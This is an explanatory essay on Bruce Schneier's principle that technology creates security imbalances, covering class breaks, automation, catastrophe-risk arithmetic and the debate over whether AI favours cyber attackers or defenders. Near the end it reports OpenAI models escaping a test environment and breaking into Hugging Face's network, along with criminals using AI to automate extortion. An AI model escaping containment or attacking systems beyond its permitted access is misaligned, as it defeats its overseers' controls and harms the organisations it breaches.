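# "Technology creates security imbalances": Bruce Schneier's principle and whether AI favours attack or defence

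## What Schneier's principle says and how technology helps attackers

"Technology creates security imbalances" is a principle that the cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier put forward in 2003. It holds that new technology upsets the balance between attackers and defenders, often to the attackers' benefit. Here, an attacker is anyone who tries to defeat a security system, and a defender is anyone who relies on it. The terms carry no moral judgment, so police officers who tap a smuggler's phone are attackers. The principle predates today's AI systems by about two decades, but it bears on the current dispute over whether AI favours attack or defence because AI is, among other things, a new form of automation.

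Schneier became known for *Applied Cryptography*, a handbook for programmers, and co-founded Counterpane Internet Security, a company that monitored its clients' networks. He now teaches at Harvard and the University of Toronto, according to *Bruce Schneier*, his biographical page on the national security site Lawfare. The principle comes from *Beyond Fear* (Schneier, 2003), a book for general readers published after the September 11 attacks. It argues that people should stop thinking of security in absolutes and treat each measure as a trade-off against money, convenience and liberty. In *Book Review*, the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis (2004) listed the book's test for any proposed measure: what it protects, what the risks are, how well it reduces them, what new risks it brings and what else people give up for it. Spinellis liked the book but complained that it has no bibliographic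 references, so readers cannot trace its many anecdotes.

The principle is the title of the seventh chapter, which directly follows one called "Attackers never change their tunes, just their instruments". The two titles make sense together because thieves have always wanted money, but a new tool changes which thefts are worth attempting.

### Two meanings of "balance"

Schneier uses the word "balance" informally. In *How Changing Technology Affects Security* (2012), he called security "a balancing act between attacker and defender" and added that the balance is always shifting because changes in technology affect both sides. A security imbalance, in this sense, is a change in what attackers can do relative to defenders, caused by a new technology. It has no unit, and the closest Schneier comes to a measure is what he calls the scope of defection, meaning how much attackers can get away with.

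Strategic studies, the academic study of war and military policy, has a stricter notion. Critics had said that the field had no agreed definition of the offence-defence balance and no way to measure it. In response, *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender uses to hold it. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to take a province that $1 million of forces defend, the ratio is 3. If a new weapon then halves the attacker's cost, the ratio falls to 1.5.

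A new weapon can help attackers even if attacking is still harder than defending. People who argue about whether a technology "favours offence" often confuse whether it makes attack easier than before with whether attack is easier than defence. Schneier's principle is about the first question. Scholars of war who call a period offence-dominant may also mean only that conquest was easier than usual, since it is almost never easier than defence.

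He has also made claims about the level. In his blog post *Attack vs. Defense in Nation-State Cyber Operations* (2017), he repeated his view that attack is easier than defence on the Internet, mainly because networked computer systems are complex and because an attacker can choose the time and method of an attack while the defender must guard against every kind. Only the complexity is a product of technology, since burglars could always choose when and how to break in. In the same post, he conceded that the balance is more even when governments attack each other's computers.

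He was commenting there on work by Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of science and technology studies, who doubts that a cost ratio alone can describe computer attacks. Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, analysed Stuxnet, the operation against Iran's nuclear programme, and argued that the calculation must include the value of an operation as well as its cost to both sides. An attack can cost less than the defence and still not be worth mounting. She also found that the balance depends heavily on the skill of the organisations involved, and that attackers lose some of their advantage when the target is physical infrastructure rather than an information network. The review *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reports a lean towards offence but no consensus on where the balance now stands. It sets that dispute aside and considers only which way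 AI may push the balance, an approach that also suits Schneier's principle.

### Three readings of the principle

The chapter title leaves open which side the imbalance favours, and two early reviewers read it differently. Robert Slade, a prolific reviewer of security books, wrote in *"Beyond Fear", Bruce Schneier* that technology creates "imbalances in existing power structures", which would cover a gain for either side (Slade, 2004). The newspaper writer Paul Glister gave a more one-sided reading in *Fears—Real and Illusory*, writing that technology tends to create new kinds of threat (Glister, 2004).

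The mildest version of the principle is that technology shifts the balance between attack and defence, one way or the other. Hardly anyone would dispute that. The book has an example of a shift that favours defenders. According to Glister, Schneier thought that only two effective countermeasures came out of September 11, and one was a piece of equipment, the strengthened cockpit door.

In a stronger version of the principle, attackers benefit from a technology first and defenders catch up later. Schneier (2000) wrote in *Secrets and Lies*, his earlier book about computer security, that commerce systems have traditionally played catch-up with fraud. A rise in credit card theft led to online card verification, and a rise in cheque fraud led to other safeguards. Testing this version requires the dates when attackers adopted a technology and when defenders responded, and some estimate of the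 harm done in between.

In the strongest version of the principle, attackers gain permanently, and defenders remain worse off than before the technology arrived even after they adapt to it. *Secrets and Lies* comes close to this in places. Schneier warned there that catching up would not work on the Internet, because a program that automated an attack on a credit card system could reach half a million people within 24 hours. The card company would then have to choose between accepting every transaction and accepting none. Online card payment has nevertheless survived. In a preface dated January 2004, Schneier expected computers and networks to keep getting less secure for some time, but he thought security would "improve eventually", once the law made software companies liable for flaws in their products. It would therefore be a mistake to read the 2003 principle as a settled prediction that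 attackers win.

Evidence for one version of the principle does not support the next. For example, a clever new fraud shows that technology has shifted the balance, but not who will be ahead in ten years.

### Complexity and standardisation

Glister's review lists complexity first among the ways technology helps attackers. Complex systems have more vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use to make a system do what it should not. Each added part may contain a flaw, as may each connection between parts, and the number of possible connections grows faster than the number of parts. Ten parts can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. Defenders would like to find every usable flaw because an attacker needs only one. If each part had an independent 1% chance of containing a usable flaw, a system of ten parts would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a system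 of 500 parts would have more than a 99% chance. Real flaws are not independent and some parts are riskier than others, but this is roughly the reasoning behind Schneier's statement in *Secrets and Lies* that more complex systems "necessarily get less secure".

The example in Glister's review is weaker than the argument. He cites the August 2003 blackout, in which a breakdown in Ohio brought down tightly coupled systems without any attacker taking part. The blackout is good evidence that failures spread through complex systems, but it is at most suggestive about attackers, who would have to find such a weak point and know how to use it.

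Slayton (2017) argues in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* that growing complexity makes both offence and defence harder, and that skill at managing complex technology makes both easier. An intruder, for example, has to work out how an unfamiliar network fits together. If she is right, complexity favours attackers only where it burdens defenders more, which has to be investigated case by case. Schneier himself wrote in the 2004 preface that engineers already knew how to build much more secure operating systems, but that software companies did not bother because the losses fell on their customers. Some of what looks like a technological imbalance therefore results from who bears the losses.

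It is easier to see how standardisation helps attackers. It makes possible what Schneier calls a class break, an attack that works against every copy of a system. Glister picked out the example of garage doors from *Beyond Fear*. A thief has to pick manual locks one at a time, but a single device can open all the garages on a street if they have automatic openers. Schneier (2016) returned to the idea in *Class Breaks*, using the example of hotel rooms. A design flaw in an electronic lock may let someone make a key card that opens every door, and if the locks are online, someone could open them all at once remotely.

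Class breaks change the pattern of losses as well as their size. Schneier compares ordinary crime to house fires, which strike a few homes in a neighbourhood each year, and class breaks to floods, which strike every home or none. If 10,000 locks each have a separate 1% chance of failing in a given year, about 100 will fail, and the yearly total will seldom be far outside the range of 80 to 120. If they all share one flaw, with a 1% chance that somebody finds it that year, the average is still 100, but in 99 years out of 100 no locks fail and in the remaining year all 10,000 do. An insurer could comfortably cover the separate locks but go bankrupt on the identical ones. A standardised system can therefore look very safe for a long time. Schneier calls the result "a differently secure world" and denies that it is inherently less secure. He also notes that the flood comparison is imperfect,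 because attackers study the defences and look for gaps.

Slade doubted that the term "class break" added much. He thought it overlapped with ideas that security engineers already had, including the single point of failure (one component whose loss brings down the whole) and least common mechanism (the rule that users should share as little machinery as possible). His objection has some merit, since a master key to a block of flats was a class break long before computers. The newer examples differ mostly in how many systems a single break exposes.

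### Automation, distance and propagation

In 1996 Willis Robinson, a worker at a Taco Bell in Maryland, reprogrammed a computerised till. When a cashier rang up a $2.99 item, the screen showed $2.99 but the machine recorded a sale of one cent, leaving an unrecorded $2.98 in the drawer. Robinson took $3,600 this way, equivalent to about 1,200 such sales, and was caught only because he bragged. Glister, who retells the story from *Beyond Fear*, points out that the computer let Robinson set up the theft once and have his honest colleagues carry it out at all hours, whereas a dishonest cashier with a manual or electric till would have had to repeat the trick in plain view.

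Robinson's method relied only on automation. He had to be on the premises, he altered a single till, and he did not pass the method on. Three years before *Beyond Fear*, *Secrets and Lies* described what happens when automation combines with two other features of the Internet, which Schneier called action at a distance and technique propagation. He wrote that any one of the three was bad and that together they were "horrifying".

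Schneier argues that automation makes attacks worthwhile even when each attempt earns little or rarely succeeds. Someone who could make perfect counterfeit nickels by hand would never make enough of them to matter. Telephone enthusiasts made free local calls from payphones for more than two decades with little effect on the phone company's earnings, because each call was worth ten cents. A pickpocket whose trick worked once in 100,000 tries could not make a living. A computer running the same trick, Schneier guessed, might find a couple of dozen victims every day, which implies about 28 attempts a second, an easy rate for a machine. Businesses had grown used to ignoring small losses because preventing them cost more than the losses themselves, a habit that automation makes dangerous.

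Action at a distance is the ability to attack a target without being near it. Schneier gives the example of a warehouse owner in Buffalo, who has to worry only about criminals willing to drive there, while the owner of a computer on the Internet has to worry about all the criminals in the world. Distance also weakens the threat of punishment. Schneier cites a hacker in St Petersburg who took $12 million from Citibank in the mid-1990s. The bank recovered most of the money but had trouble getting him extradited. He suggested that an organised gang could go further and settle in a country with weak computer crime laws, easily bribed police and no extradition treaties.

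Technique propagation is the spread of an attack method, packaged as a tool, to people who could not have invented it. Schneier illustrated it by comparing physical and electronic counterfeiting. Iran after its revolution had presses that could print nearly perfect $100 bills, but the US Treasury decided it could tolerate them because a press can print only so many notes a year. A program for counterfeiting electronic money would have no such limit, and he imagined 1,000 people having it by the next morning and 100,000 within a week. "Only the first attacker has to be skilled", he wrote. Glister found the same idea in *Beyond Fear*, in the "script kiddie" who downloads an automated tool and runs it without knowing how it works. Schneier observed that the people who knocked major websites offline in early 2000 had needed only to download a script and run it.

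### How the mechanisms combine

Slade's main objection to the seventh chapter was that it did not join its claims together. He accepted that technology creates imbalances and that complexity and shared mechanisms weaken security. What he could not find was a clear account of how these facts relate to one another. The criticism is fair to a list of mechanisms, but the gap can be filled. Schneier did it in words in his 2016 essay, where one capable person discovers a flaw, writes software that exploits it, runs the software over the Internet and hands it to people who lack the skill. A line of arithmetic does it more exactly. For an attacker who is after money,

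expected profit = N × (p × V − c) − F

where N is the number of targets tried, p the chance of success against each, V the yield of a success, c the cost of one try and F the cost of working out the attack in the first place. Complexity tends to raise p or lower F, because there are more flaws to find. Standardisation lets the attacker pay F once for a whole class of targets. Automation cuts c. Distance raises N from the buildings within driving range to every machine on the network. Propagation brings F close to zero for everyone after the inventor.

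A hypothetical fraud shows how large the effect can be. Suppose it succeeds once in 100,000 tries and yields $1,000 each time, so the average try brings in one cent. If each try is made by hand and costs $5, the fraudster spends $500,000 for every $1,000 gained. Nobody does this, so the defender is safe without doing anything. If software makes each try for $0.0001, a campaign against 10 million targets costs $1,000, succeeds about 100 times and brings in $100,000. The fraud becomes profitable because each try costs less, even though the flaw is no worse and the victims are no more careless.

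In the same example, if a defence stops nine frauds in ten, the fraudster still takes $10,000 on an outlay of $1,000. To make the campaign only break even, the defender must cut the success rate a hundredfold, to one in 10 million, or raise the cost of each try to a cent. Limits on the number of tries reduce N instead. The example overstates the attacker's profit in some respects, since it leaves out the work of devising the fraud, the risk of arrest and the likelihood that 10 million attempts will attract attention. Without any defence, these factors would have to reduce the profit by $99,000 before the fraud stopped making money.

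The same arithmetic applies to defenders. When *Secrets and Lies* came out, the software writer Jon Udell accepted in *Bruce Schneier's Secrets and Lies* (2000) that automation, distance and propagation help "the bad guys", but observed that they also help everybody else. One clever defender can discover and spread a fix, just as one clever attacker can discover and spread an exploit (a working method or program that uses a vulnerability). In the formula, whoever writes a patch, a change that removes a vulnerability, also incurs F only once, and standardisation means that the same patch fits every copy of the system.

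This is a serious objection to any claim that networks inherently help attackers, though Udell himself did not take it very far and still expected a steady and probably growing stream of incidents. It establishes that exploits and patches are equally easy to copy, but exploits take effect sooner. An exploit works as soon as one person runs it against one unprotected machine, while a patch protects only the systems on which somebody installs it, and defenders are often slow to do so.

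## Whether attackers gain for good or only gain first

Slow patching is one example of a delay that Schneier considers general. In his 2012 essay on changing technology, he gave two reasons why new technology helps attackers more than defenders. An attacker can adopt it immediately and alone, while defenders have to agree, find the money and train people. Defenders also have to guard every route into a system, while an attacker needs only one. Schneier does not separate the two reasons, but the need to organise explains only a head start. The need to guard every route could explain a lasting advantage.

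### The getaway car and the police car

Schneier illustrates the delay with an example from the end of the horse-and-buggy era. A bank robber could use a new motorcar as a getaway vehicle straight away, but a police department had to decide that it needed a car, get the budget, choose a model, buy it, write policies and train its officers. If only one town did all this, the robber could move to the next. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Black Hat 2012* (2012), Schneier told a conference that year that attackers have "a shorter procurement cycle". He saw the same pattern in online crime. New criminal groups established themselves within a decade or so of the Internet's commercialisation, while police forces took most of a decade to catch up because they could not fire their old detectives and replace them with people who understood computers.

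The police can still buy cars eventually, so the argument supports only a head start for attackers. In his late 2013 essay *The Battle for Power on the Internet*, Schneier called this delay a "security gap" and expected it to grow as technology changed faster. His reasoning supports more gaps better than it supports longer ones, but gaps can overlap. Suppose defenders always need ten years to catch up. If an important technology arrives every 20 years, attackers have a head start half the time. If one arrives every two years, attackers have five head starts at once, so defenders never catch up completely even though each advantage is temporary.

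The physician John Sotos described an extreme case of this in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017). He imagined a million possible biological attacks, each of which takes a year to counter. If they arrive one after another, the population is exposed for a million years, even though every defence succeeds.

Defenders have to guard every route indefinitely. Schneier calls this predicament "the position of the interior", a phrase he borrows from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, and adds that attackers get to try each new route first. Society then responds, with shoe scanners after a shoe bomber and with better banknotes after better counterfeits. Some defences work without foreseeing every route, including several on Schneier's own list of exceptions. If defenders did need that foresight, technology that added routes faster than anyone could close them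 would leave defenders permanently worse off.

### Technologies that favoured defenders

Fingerprinting let the police identify suspects who had already left the scene, and criminals got nothing comparable from it. Schneier puts car immobilisers, house alarms and computer authentication in the same group. He also lists radio, which criminals could use too, but he judged that it helped street policemen more.

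He does not say what these technologies have in common. One answer is that most of them work whichever route the attacker takes. A detective can lift a print from a safe whichever window the burglar used. An immobiliser stops the engine whether the thief smashed the glass or picked the lock. A check at a point every user has to pass, such as authentication, leaves defenders with far less to guard, although an attacker who finds a way round that point escapes the check.

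The technologies other than radio are also of little use to the other side. Criminals and police can both use cars, but a house alarm doesn't help a burglar break in. The speed of adoption explains less about which side a technology favours. A homeowner can fit an alarm without asking anyone, but the police had to collect prints and train examiners before fingerprinting was much use. Fingerprinting still favoured defenders, because criminals had no rival use for it while the police were organising it.

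These examples show that a technology can favour defenders from the start, but not how much defenders gained or for how long. Schneier gives no crime figures for any of them, and attackers can adapt to most of the technologies, for example by wearing gloves to avoid leaving fingerprints.

Both police and criminals had radio, but it was more useful to the police because a larger organisation has more people to coordinate. A police force can radio officers across a city and send them all to one street, whereas two burglars have little to coordinate.

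### The quick and the strong

Schneier turned that idea into a general account of power in *The Quick vs. the Strong*, a 2017 commentary on a novel by Cory Doctorow. He argued that nimble outsiders benefit first from a new technology, but that large institutions benefit more once they work out how to use it, because they have "more raw power to magnify". The outsiders include hackers and criminals, but also dissidents and marginalised groups.

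Whether institutions end up ahead depends on whether one compares power by ratio or by difference. Suppose an outsider has 1 unit of power, an institution has 100, and a technology doubles the power of whoever adopts it. If only the outsider has adopted it, the ratio of outsider to institutional power rises from 1:100 to 2:100. Once the institution adopts it too, the ratio returns to 1:100, but the gap has grown from 99 units to 198. In relative terms, the institution's adoption only cancels the outsider's gain, even though the institution had more power to magnify. To come out ahead in relative terms, the institution must also use the technology better, which Schneier believes it does.

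Attackers are sometimes the slower and more powerful side. In his 2013 essay, Schneier observed that Syrian dissidents used Facebook to organise and that the Syrian government then used it to identify dissidents to arrest. Dissidents who rely on anonymity are defenders, and the secret police who try to identify them are attackers. Here the defenders adopted the technology first and the attackers gained more from it later, the reverse of the bank robber's story. A government that wants to attack also has to pass budgets and train staff. Schneier's argument about delay therefore supports the claim that small groups adopt technology before large ones, which means that attackers adopt it before defenders only when the attackers are the small group.

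In 2017 Schneier thought the trends favoured the strong. A few companies controlled much of what people did online, and governments in Russia, China, Britain and the United States were extending their control or surveillance. He also thought the balance of power moved in cycles, and that newer technologies could easily shift it back within another 20 years. The Internet had been through at most one such cycle by then, so there was little evidence for his forecast.

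### When one attacker is enough

If attackers only gain first, society can recover by catching up, provided it survives until then. Schneier (2013), in *Our Security Models Will Never Work*, doubted that it always would. Societies mostly leave objects unrestricted and punish people who do harm with them. They let people own baseball bats and arrest those who use them in a riot, because they can tolerate the occasional riot. As weapons become more destructive, society can tolerate fewer people using them. If each criminal can do ten times the damage, it can tolerate only a tenth as many criminals for the same total harm. Meanwhile, population growth increases the number of offenders even if their percentage stays the same, as Schneier pointed out in *Technological Advances*, a chapter of his 2012 book *Liars and Outliers*.

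When one person can do catastrophic damage, even a single attacker is too many. Governments respond with surveillance and bans, which Schneier thought worked better against amateurs than against professionals and could never be perfect. He expected that a hobbyist would eventually be able to set off a nuclear weapon or print a lethal virus. He wrote that the odds of someone destroying a group they belong to approach certainty as doing so becomes easier and the group grows.

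He gave no formula, but the usual one for at least one event among many independent chances fits his claim:

chance of catastrophe = 1 − (1 − p)^N

where p is each person's chance of causing the catastrophe in a given period and N is the number of people. Take p as one in ten billion. For a group of a thousand, the result is one in ten million, which anyone would ignore. For eight billion people it is about 55%. If the period is a year and nothing changes, the figure after two years is about 80%. The value of p is arbitrary, however, and the result depends heavily on it. At one in a trillion, the chance for eight billion people falls to 0.8%.

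Sotos published a version of this model in which N covers only people with the means to end civilisation, and p is the yearly chance that one of them uses it. With 10,000 such people and a yearly chance of one in ten million each, the risk reaches 1% after ten years and 50% after about 700. To judge how many people might one day qualify, he counted almost 180,000 who had published five or more papers on genetic techniques in eight years, though he conceded that far fewer were engineering organisms. He had no comparable data on how likely any of them was to attack.

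The formula holds only if people act independently. Suppose instead that the eight billion people belong to groups of 1,000 that always act together, and each group has the same chance of one in ten billion. There are then only eight million separate chances, and the risk drops from 55% to 0.08%. Real dependence can raise or lower the risk. A failed plot may lead governments to lock up the materials, which lowers everyone else's chance, while a published recipe raises it.

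Differences between people raise the risk. An average of one in ten billion across eight billion people could mean that one person has an 80% chance of causing the catastrophe and everyone else has none. The danger is then 80%, not 55%. Sotos makes the same point with a person who acquires the skills in order to use them. Newcomers to a technology may also differ from the people who already have it. In an essay excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that most individual bad actors are disturbed and unpredictable, and that the unskilled among them might have gained most from AI that made mass killing easier. If so, p would rise along with the number of capable people. He also noted evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated, so lack of skill cannot be the only thing that has held them back.

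A fixed p matters most over long periods. A steady risk of 1% a year adds up to 63% over a century and keeps rising towards certainty. If the yearly risk starts at 1% but halves every decade, the total never exceeds about 18%. Schneier's "certainty" therefore depends on defences failing to reduce the risk fast enough, not just on security being imperfect.

Schneier (2017) made this race explicit in *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?*, a reply to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has documented a long decline in violence. Schneier argued that Pinker's trends describe the average person with average technology, whereas the danger comes from the most extreme person with the most extreme technology. Destructive capability seemed to him to be growing exponentially and moral progress only linearly, but he gave no measurements of either. He suggested that, unless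 some other factor keeps destructive capability from overtaking moral progress, this might explain why we see no alien civilisations.

In *Myth of the Lone Villain*, an essay in The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly denies that one person's power to kill has grown. Weapons experts told him that an individual acting alone could kill hundreds of people, whether with old methods such as fire and poison or with machine guns and drones. The 19 hijackers of September 11 killed about 150 people each. The atomic bombs killed between 100,000 and 400,000 people, but the project that built them employed 130,000. Kelly argues that more powerful technology needs more people, and that some of them will resist using it to kill.

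Kelly admits that he did not search the historical record. He also divides the number of dead by everyone who built the weapon, which does not measure how much harm one person could do with a finished one. His argument is weakest for things that copy themselves, such as viruses, because infecting a larger city does not take more people. Kelly doubts, however, that anyone could develop and test a virus alone. His figures are a fair reason to think that p has been very low so far, but they are weaker evidence about a future in which a tool replaces the team.

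### The bird and the sewage plant

Ten years before he predicted near-certain catastrophe, Schneier (2003) told Congress in *Testimony before the Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Science, and Research and Development* that people were worrying about the wrong danger. He agreed that attacks were getting worse. Malicious programs that had once taken weeks to spread now took minutes, and point-and-click tools had reduced the skill attackers needed. He cited the Honeynet Project, which put computers online to see what happened to them. A server with a standard Linux installation lasted less than 72 hours on average before someone broke in, and the fastest break-in took 15 minutes.

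Schneier still considered the Internet "reasonably safe from a catastrophic collapse", and thought nobody needed to worry about cyberterrorism yet. Engineers had designed power and telephone systems to limit the damage from accidents, with manual overrides, and those systems had already survived blackouts and software failures. Terrorists would also struggle to predict what an attack would do. In January 2003 a worm called SQL Slammer accidentally disrupted 13,000 Bank of America cash machines. According to Schneier, no security expert had known beforehand that the machines were exposed to it.

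His closest example of a cyberterrorist attack came from Australia, where Vitek Boden broke into the computer network of a sewage plant on the Sunshine Coast in 2000. Over two months, he released about a million litres of sewage into local waterways and parks, which took a week to clean up. Roughly two months afterwards, a transformer in the Ohio River valley exploded when a bird settled on it. The failures that followed spilled about ten times as much sewage, which took much longer and cost much more to clean up.

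The story compares only one attacker with one bird. Congressman Jim Gibbons of Nevada knew of no other such case, according to the House Select Committee on Homeland Security's official record of the hearing, *Overview of the Cyber Problem* (2005). He cautiously concluded that the attack showed what a malicious individual could do but did not bear out the talk of catastrophe. Unlike a bird, an attacker can also choose the transformer whose loss would do the most damage, then attack another. The testimony is stronger where it separates successful attacks on parts of the network from the destruction of the whole, which the catastrophe formula merges. An unprotected machine was almost certain to be broken into, but the network as a whole kept working.

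Schneier relied on that gap between a successful attack and a catastrophe when he wrote in 2013 that the best answer available was resilience, meaning systems built to survive unexpected and devastating attacks. He pointed out that the United States had survived the flooding of New Orleans in Hurricane Katrina, and that more Americans died in car crashes each month than had died on September 11. Resilience raises the damage an attack must do before society fails to recover. It therefore lowers p for the only event the formula counts, even though it does not make attacks rarer.

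He thought this would only gain time, because technology would keep advancing and nobody knew how to adapt defences fast enough. That follows if destructive power grows exponentially and resilience improves only once. If the damage that one attacker can do doubles every ten years, a society that learns to withstand ten times as much gains about 33 years. If resilience keeps improving at the same rate as destructive power, the gain lasts indefinitely. Schneier offered no estimate of either rate, and by the end of 2013 he sounded less gloomy. In his essay on the battle for power, he wrote that society would probably neither end in a police state nor be destroyed by its fringes.

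## Arguments over whether AI favours attackers or defenders

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance* (2018), Schneier thought AI might help defenders more than attackers, as fingerprinting and police radio had. He reasoned that computers are fast and work on a huge scale, so they can infect millions of machines or scan code for familiar kinds of flaw. People are better at telling a real attack from a false alarm and deciding how to respond, but they are slow, and repetitive work bores them. Schneier thought defence was worse off than attack because of its human components, so if AI took over the human tasks, both sides would benefit, but defenders would benefit more. He hoped only that AI would bring defence "up to par with offense", and he expected it to create new asymmetries that nobody could foresee.

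Attackers depended on slow human work too. Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) that picking a target, building an exploit and moving through an unfamiliar network all took trained people, and that there were far more vulnerable companies than trained attackers. They cite earlier research in which turning a vulnerability into an exploit took about three weeks on average. If they are right, the shortage of skilled criminals was protecting many companies, and AI removes that protection. Schneier's argument is about how quickly defenders can respond to an attack, while Murphy and Stone's is about how many attacks there will be, so both can be right. AI could improve the response to each attack and still leave defenders worse off if the number of attacks grows faster than the response improves.

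### From alarm to a delayed advantage

By October 2025 Schneier was much more worried. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, written with the security specialists Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron, he warned that AI could "tip the scales completely" towards attackers. He had been guessing in 2018 at what AI might do, but could now cite criminals who were using it, including one who had automated an extortion campaign from reconnaissance to the wording of the demands. The three also thought that defenders could no longer count on having time to patch a flaw after it became known, or on attackers being unable to exploit a flaw whose details were secret.

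The same essay sketches four overlapping phases in which defenders might respond, and calls all of this speculation. First, AI tools let many more people search for vulnerabilities and free the experts for harder problems. Second, companies make the search a routine operation, which the essay calls VulnOps. Third, developers find and fix flaws as part of producing software, before release. Finally, customers' own AI agents find and patch flaws in software that is already running, without waiting for the vendor. Only this last phase helps people whose vendor has lost interest in a product. It is also the most awkward legally, because it is unclear who is liable if a customer's patch breaks the program.

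Schneier deliberately took an optimistic view in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, published in the trade magazine CSO in April 2026. By "instant software" he meant programs that an AI writes on demand for one user, who may delete them soon afterwards. Such programs would reduce the standardisation that makes class breaks possible, and attackers usually couldn't get a copy to study. But Schneier conceded that AI-written code was then generally full of vulnerabilities, and that some of these programs would stay on networks for years.

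He counted both the diversity of software and the ability of defensive AI systems to share patches as advantages for defenders. But the more varied software becomes, the less there is to share, because a patch for a program that only one company uses doesn't help anyone else.

The essay lists five unknowns. Schneier did not know how well AI would find flaws in programs whose source code is secret, or how good it would become at writing secure code. He was also unsure how plentiful and subtle the remaining flaws would be, and whether attackers could manipulate the AI systems that defenders rely on. The fifth unknown was how quickly AI could produce reliable patches and customers could install them. He wrote that defenders would gain the advantage if this became fast, and that attackers would otherwise keep a window to strike.

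A few days later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that the company gave it only to selected organisations to repair their own software. In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026), Schneier first wrote that defenders had a temporary advantage, because it was easier for an AI to find a flaw to fix than to find one and build an exploit. Less than four weeks later, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), he wrote that finding and exploiting seemed easier than finding and fixing.

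He did not explain the reversal. The two statements are compatible if the April one is about the AI's share of the work and the May one is about the whole process of getting repaired software running. Just before the May remark, he had pointed out that many systems can't be patched and that the owners of many others don't patch them, which supports this reading.

Schneier's longer-term forecast hardly changed that spring. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, he and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan predicted that there might be "a few years of constant hacks", after which defence would probably benefit. His reason, given in May, was that AI systems would keep getting better at writing software, including secure software, and that attackers can never again use a flaw that a vendor has fixed. This matches the moderate reading of the 2003 principle, in which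 attackers gain first and defenders catch up.

The weak point of the forecast is that attack tools will also keep improving. Schneier himself noted in July, in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, that newer models will attack software that older models wrote. Code that is secure by one year's standards may not be secure two years later. The "endgame" he described in May would then require defenders to keep re-examining old code with the latest models, and anyone who stopped would fall behind again.

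### Ability without skill

In the summer of 2026 Schneier turned from the flaws to the people who exploit them, arguing in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* that computers had separated skill from ability, which used to be nearly the same thing. Script kiddies already relied on ready-made tools, and AI extends this technique propagation to attacks that nobody has packaged in advance. AI also gives people the capability to commit serious crimes without the long training that once came with it. Schneier thought such training also instils a moral code, which in his view is why murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare.

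Schneier offered no evidence that training restrains people, and there are other possible explanations. Long training may put off impulsive people, for instance. Either way, AI would let in people whom the training used to keep out. A reader of his blog objected that ten orders of magnitude more script kiddies would not matter, because a defence that stops one of them will stop them all, but admitted that if one can get in, they all can. More attackers therefore matter mainly when a system is poorly defended.

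Schneier doubted that AI companies could keep dangerous abilities from the public. A model that can find a flaw in order to fix it can also be used to exploit it, and people can run open models on their own computers without safeguards. By late July he was calling all attempts at control futile, and he thought restrictions could harm defenders. That month OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, the safeguards on the leading American models blocked the work, so the company turned to a Chinese model, GLM-5.2.

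Parts of his argument are in tension. He says freely available models are nearly as good as the best ones, which would mean Hugging Face lost little by using one. But if defenders badly need the best models, keeping those models from attackers for even a few months has some value. The case against restrictions is strongest when defenders obey them and attackers do not. For example, an American hospital may be unwilling to send its network records to a foreign model, but a criminal would have no qualms about doing so.

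### Why more searching can help attackers first

There is a mathematical argument for expecting years of trouble followed by a defensive advantage. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, asked in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. Better AI amounts to such an increase, because it lets each side search more code for the same money. In their model of software vulnerabilities,

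expected usable flaws = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

where N is the number of flaws in the system, and A and D are the numbers that the attacker's and the defender's efforts would be expected to find. The "min" only ensures that nobody finds more flaws than exist. The formula multiplies the number of flaws the attacker finds by the share of all flaws that the defender missed.

In a toy model with invented numbers, a program has 20 flaws and each side independently finds each flaw with probability x. The attacker finds 20x flaws on average and the defender misses a share 1 − x of those, so 20x(1 − x) remain usable. This number is 1.8 when x is 0.1, rises to a maximum of 5 when x is 0.5, and falls to 0.2 when x is 0.99. Better searching helps the attacker at first because the two sides seldom find the same flaws, but eventually the defender finds nearly all of them and the attacker can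 use few of the flaws it finds.

An attacker may need only one flaw, so an average of 0.2 flaws is less reassuring than it looks. In the toy model, the chance that at least one usable flaw remains is about 85% when x is 0.1 and more than 99% when x is 0.5. When the defender finds 99% of the flaws, the chance is still about 18%.

Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same rise and fall in a model of ground invasions, where a small army has to leave gaps along a border and a large enough one does not. They gave four conditions that together produce the pattern:

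- A defender who fully covers a point can stop an attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, there are gaps that the attacker can use.
- An attack that fails at every point fails altogether, while success at one point is enough to matter.

They doubted that missile defence meets the second condition, because a ship's interceptors would eventually interfere with one another. If so, the attacker would keep benefiting as both sides built more missiles. A shift in the defender's favour therefore depends on whether defenders can ever cover everything.

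The software model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe showed favours the defender. In the extreme case where both find all the same flaws and the defender patches them at once, no usable flaws remain, however hard the two sides search. The model also assumes that the number of flaws is fixed, however, and this favours the defender because programmers add new ones all the time. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the long run would decisively favour defence only if defenders could find most of the flaws in their systems and outpace the arrival of new ones. They cited Schneier's 2018 essay on whether that was plausible.

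### Organisations that patch late

In the model, a flaw stops mattering as soon as the defender finds it. If patches instead reach only 60% of the systems running the program, those systems have 20x(1 − x) usable flaws each. The other 40% have 20x each, because every flaw the attacker finds still works on them. The average across all systems is 20x(1 − 0.6x).

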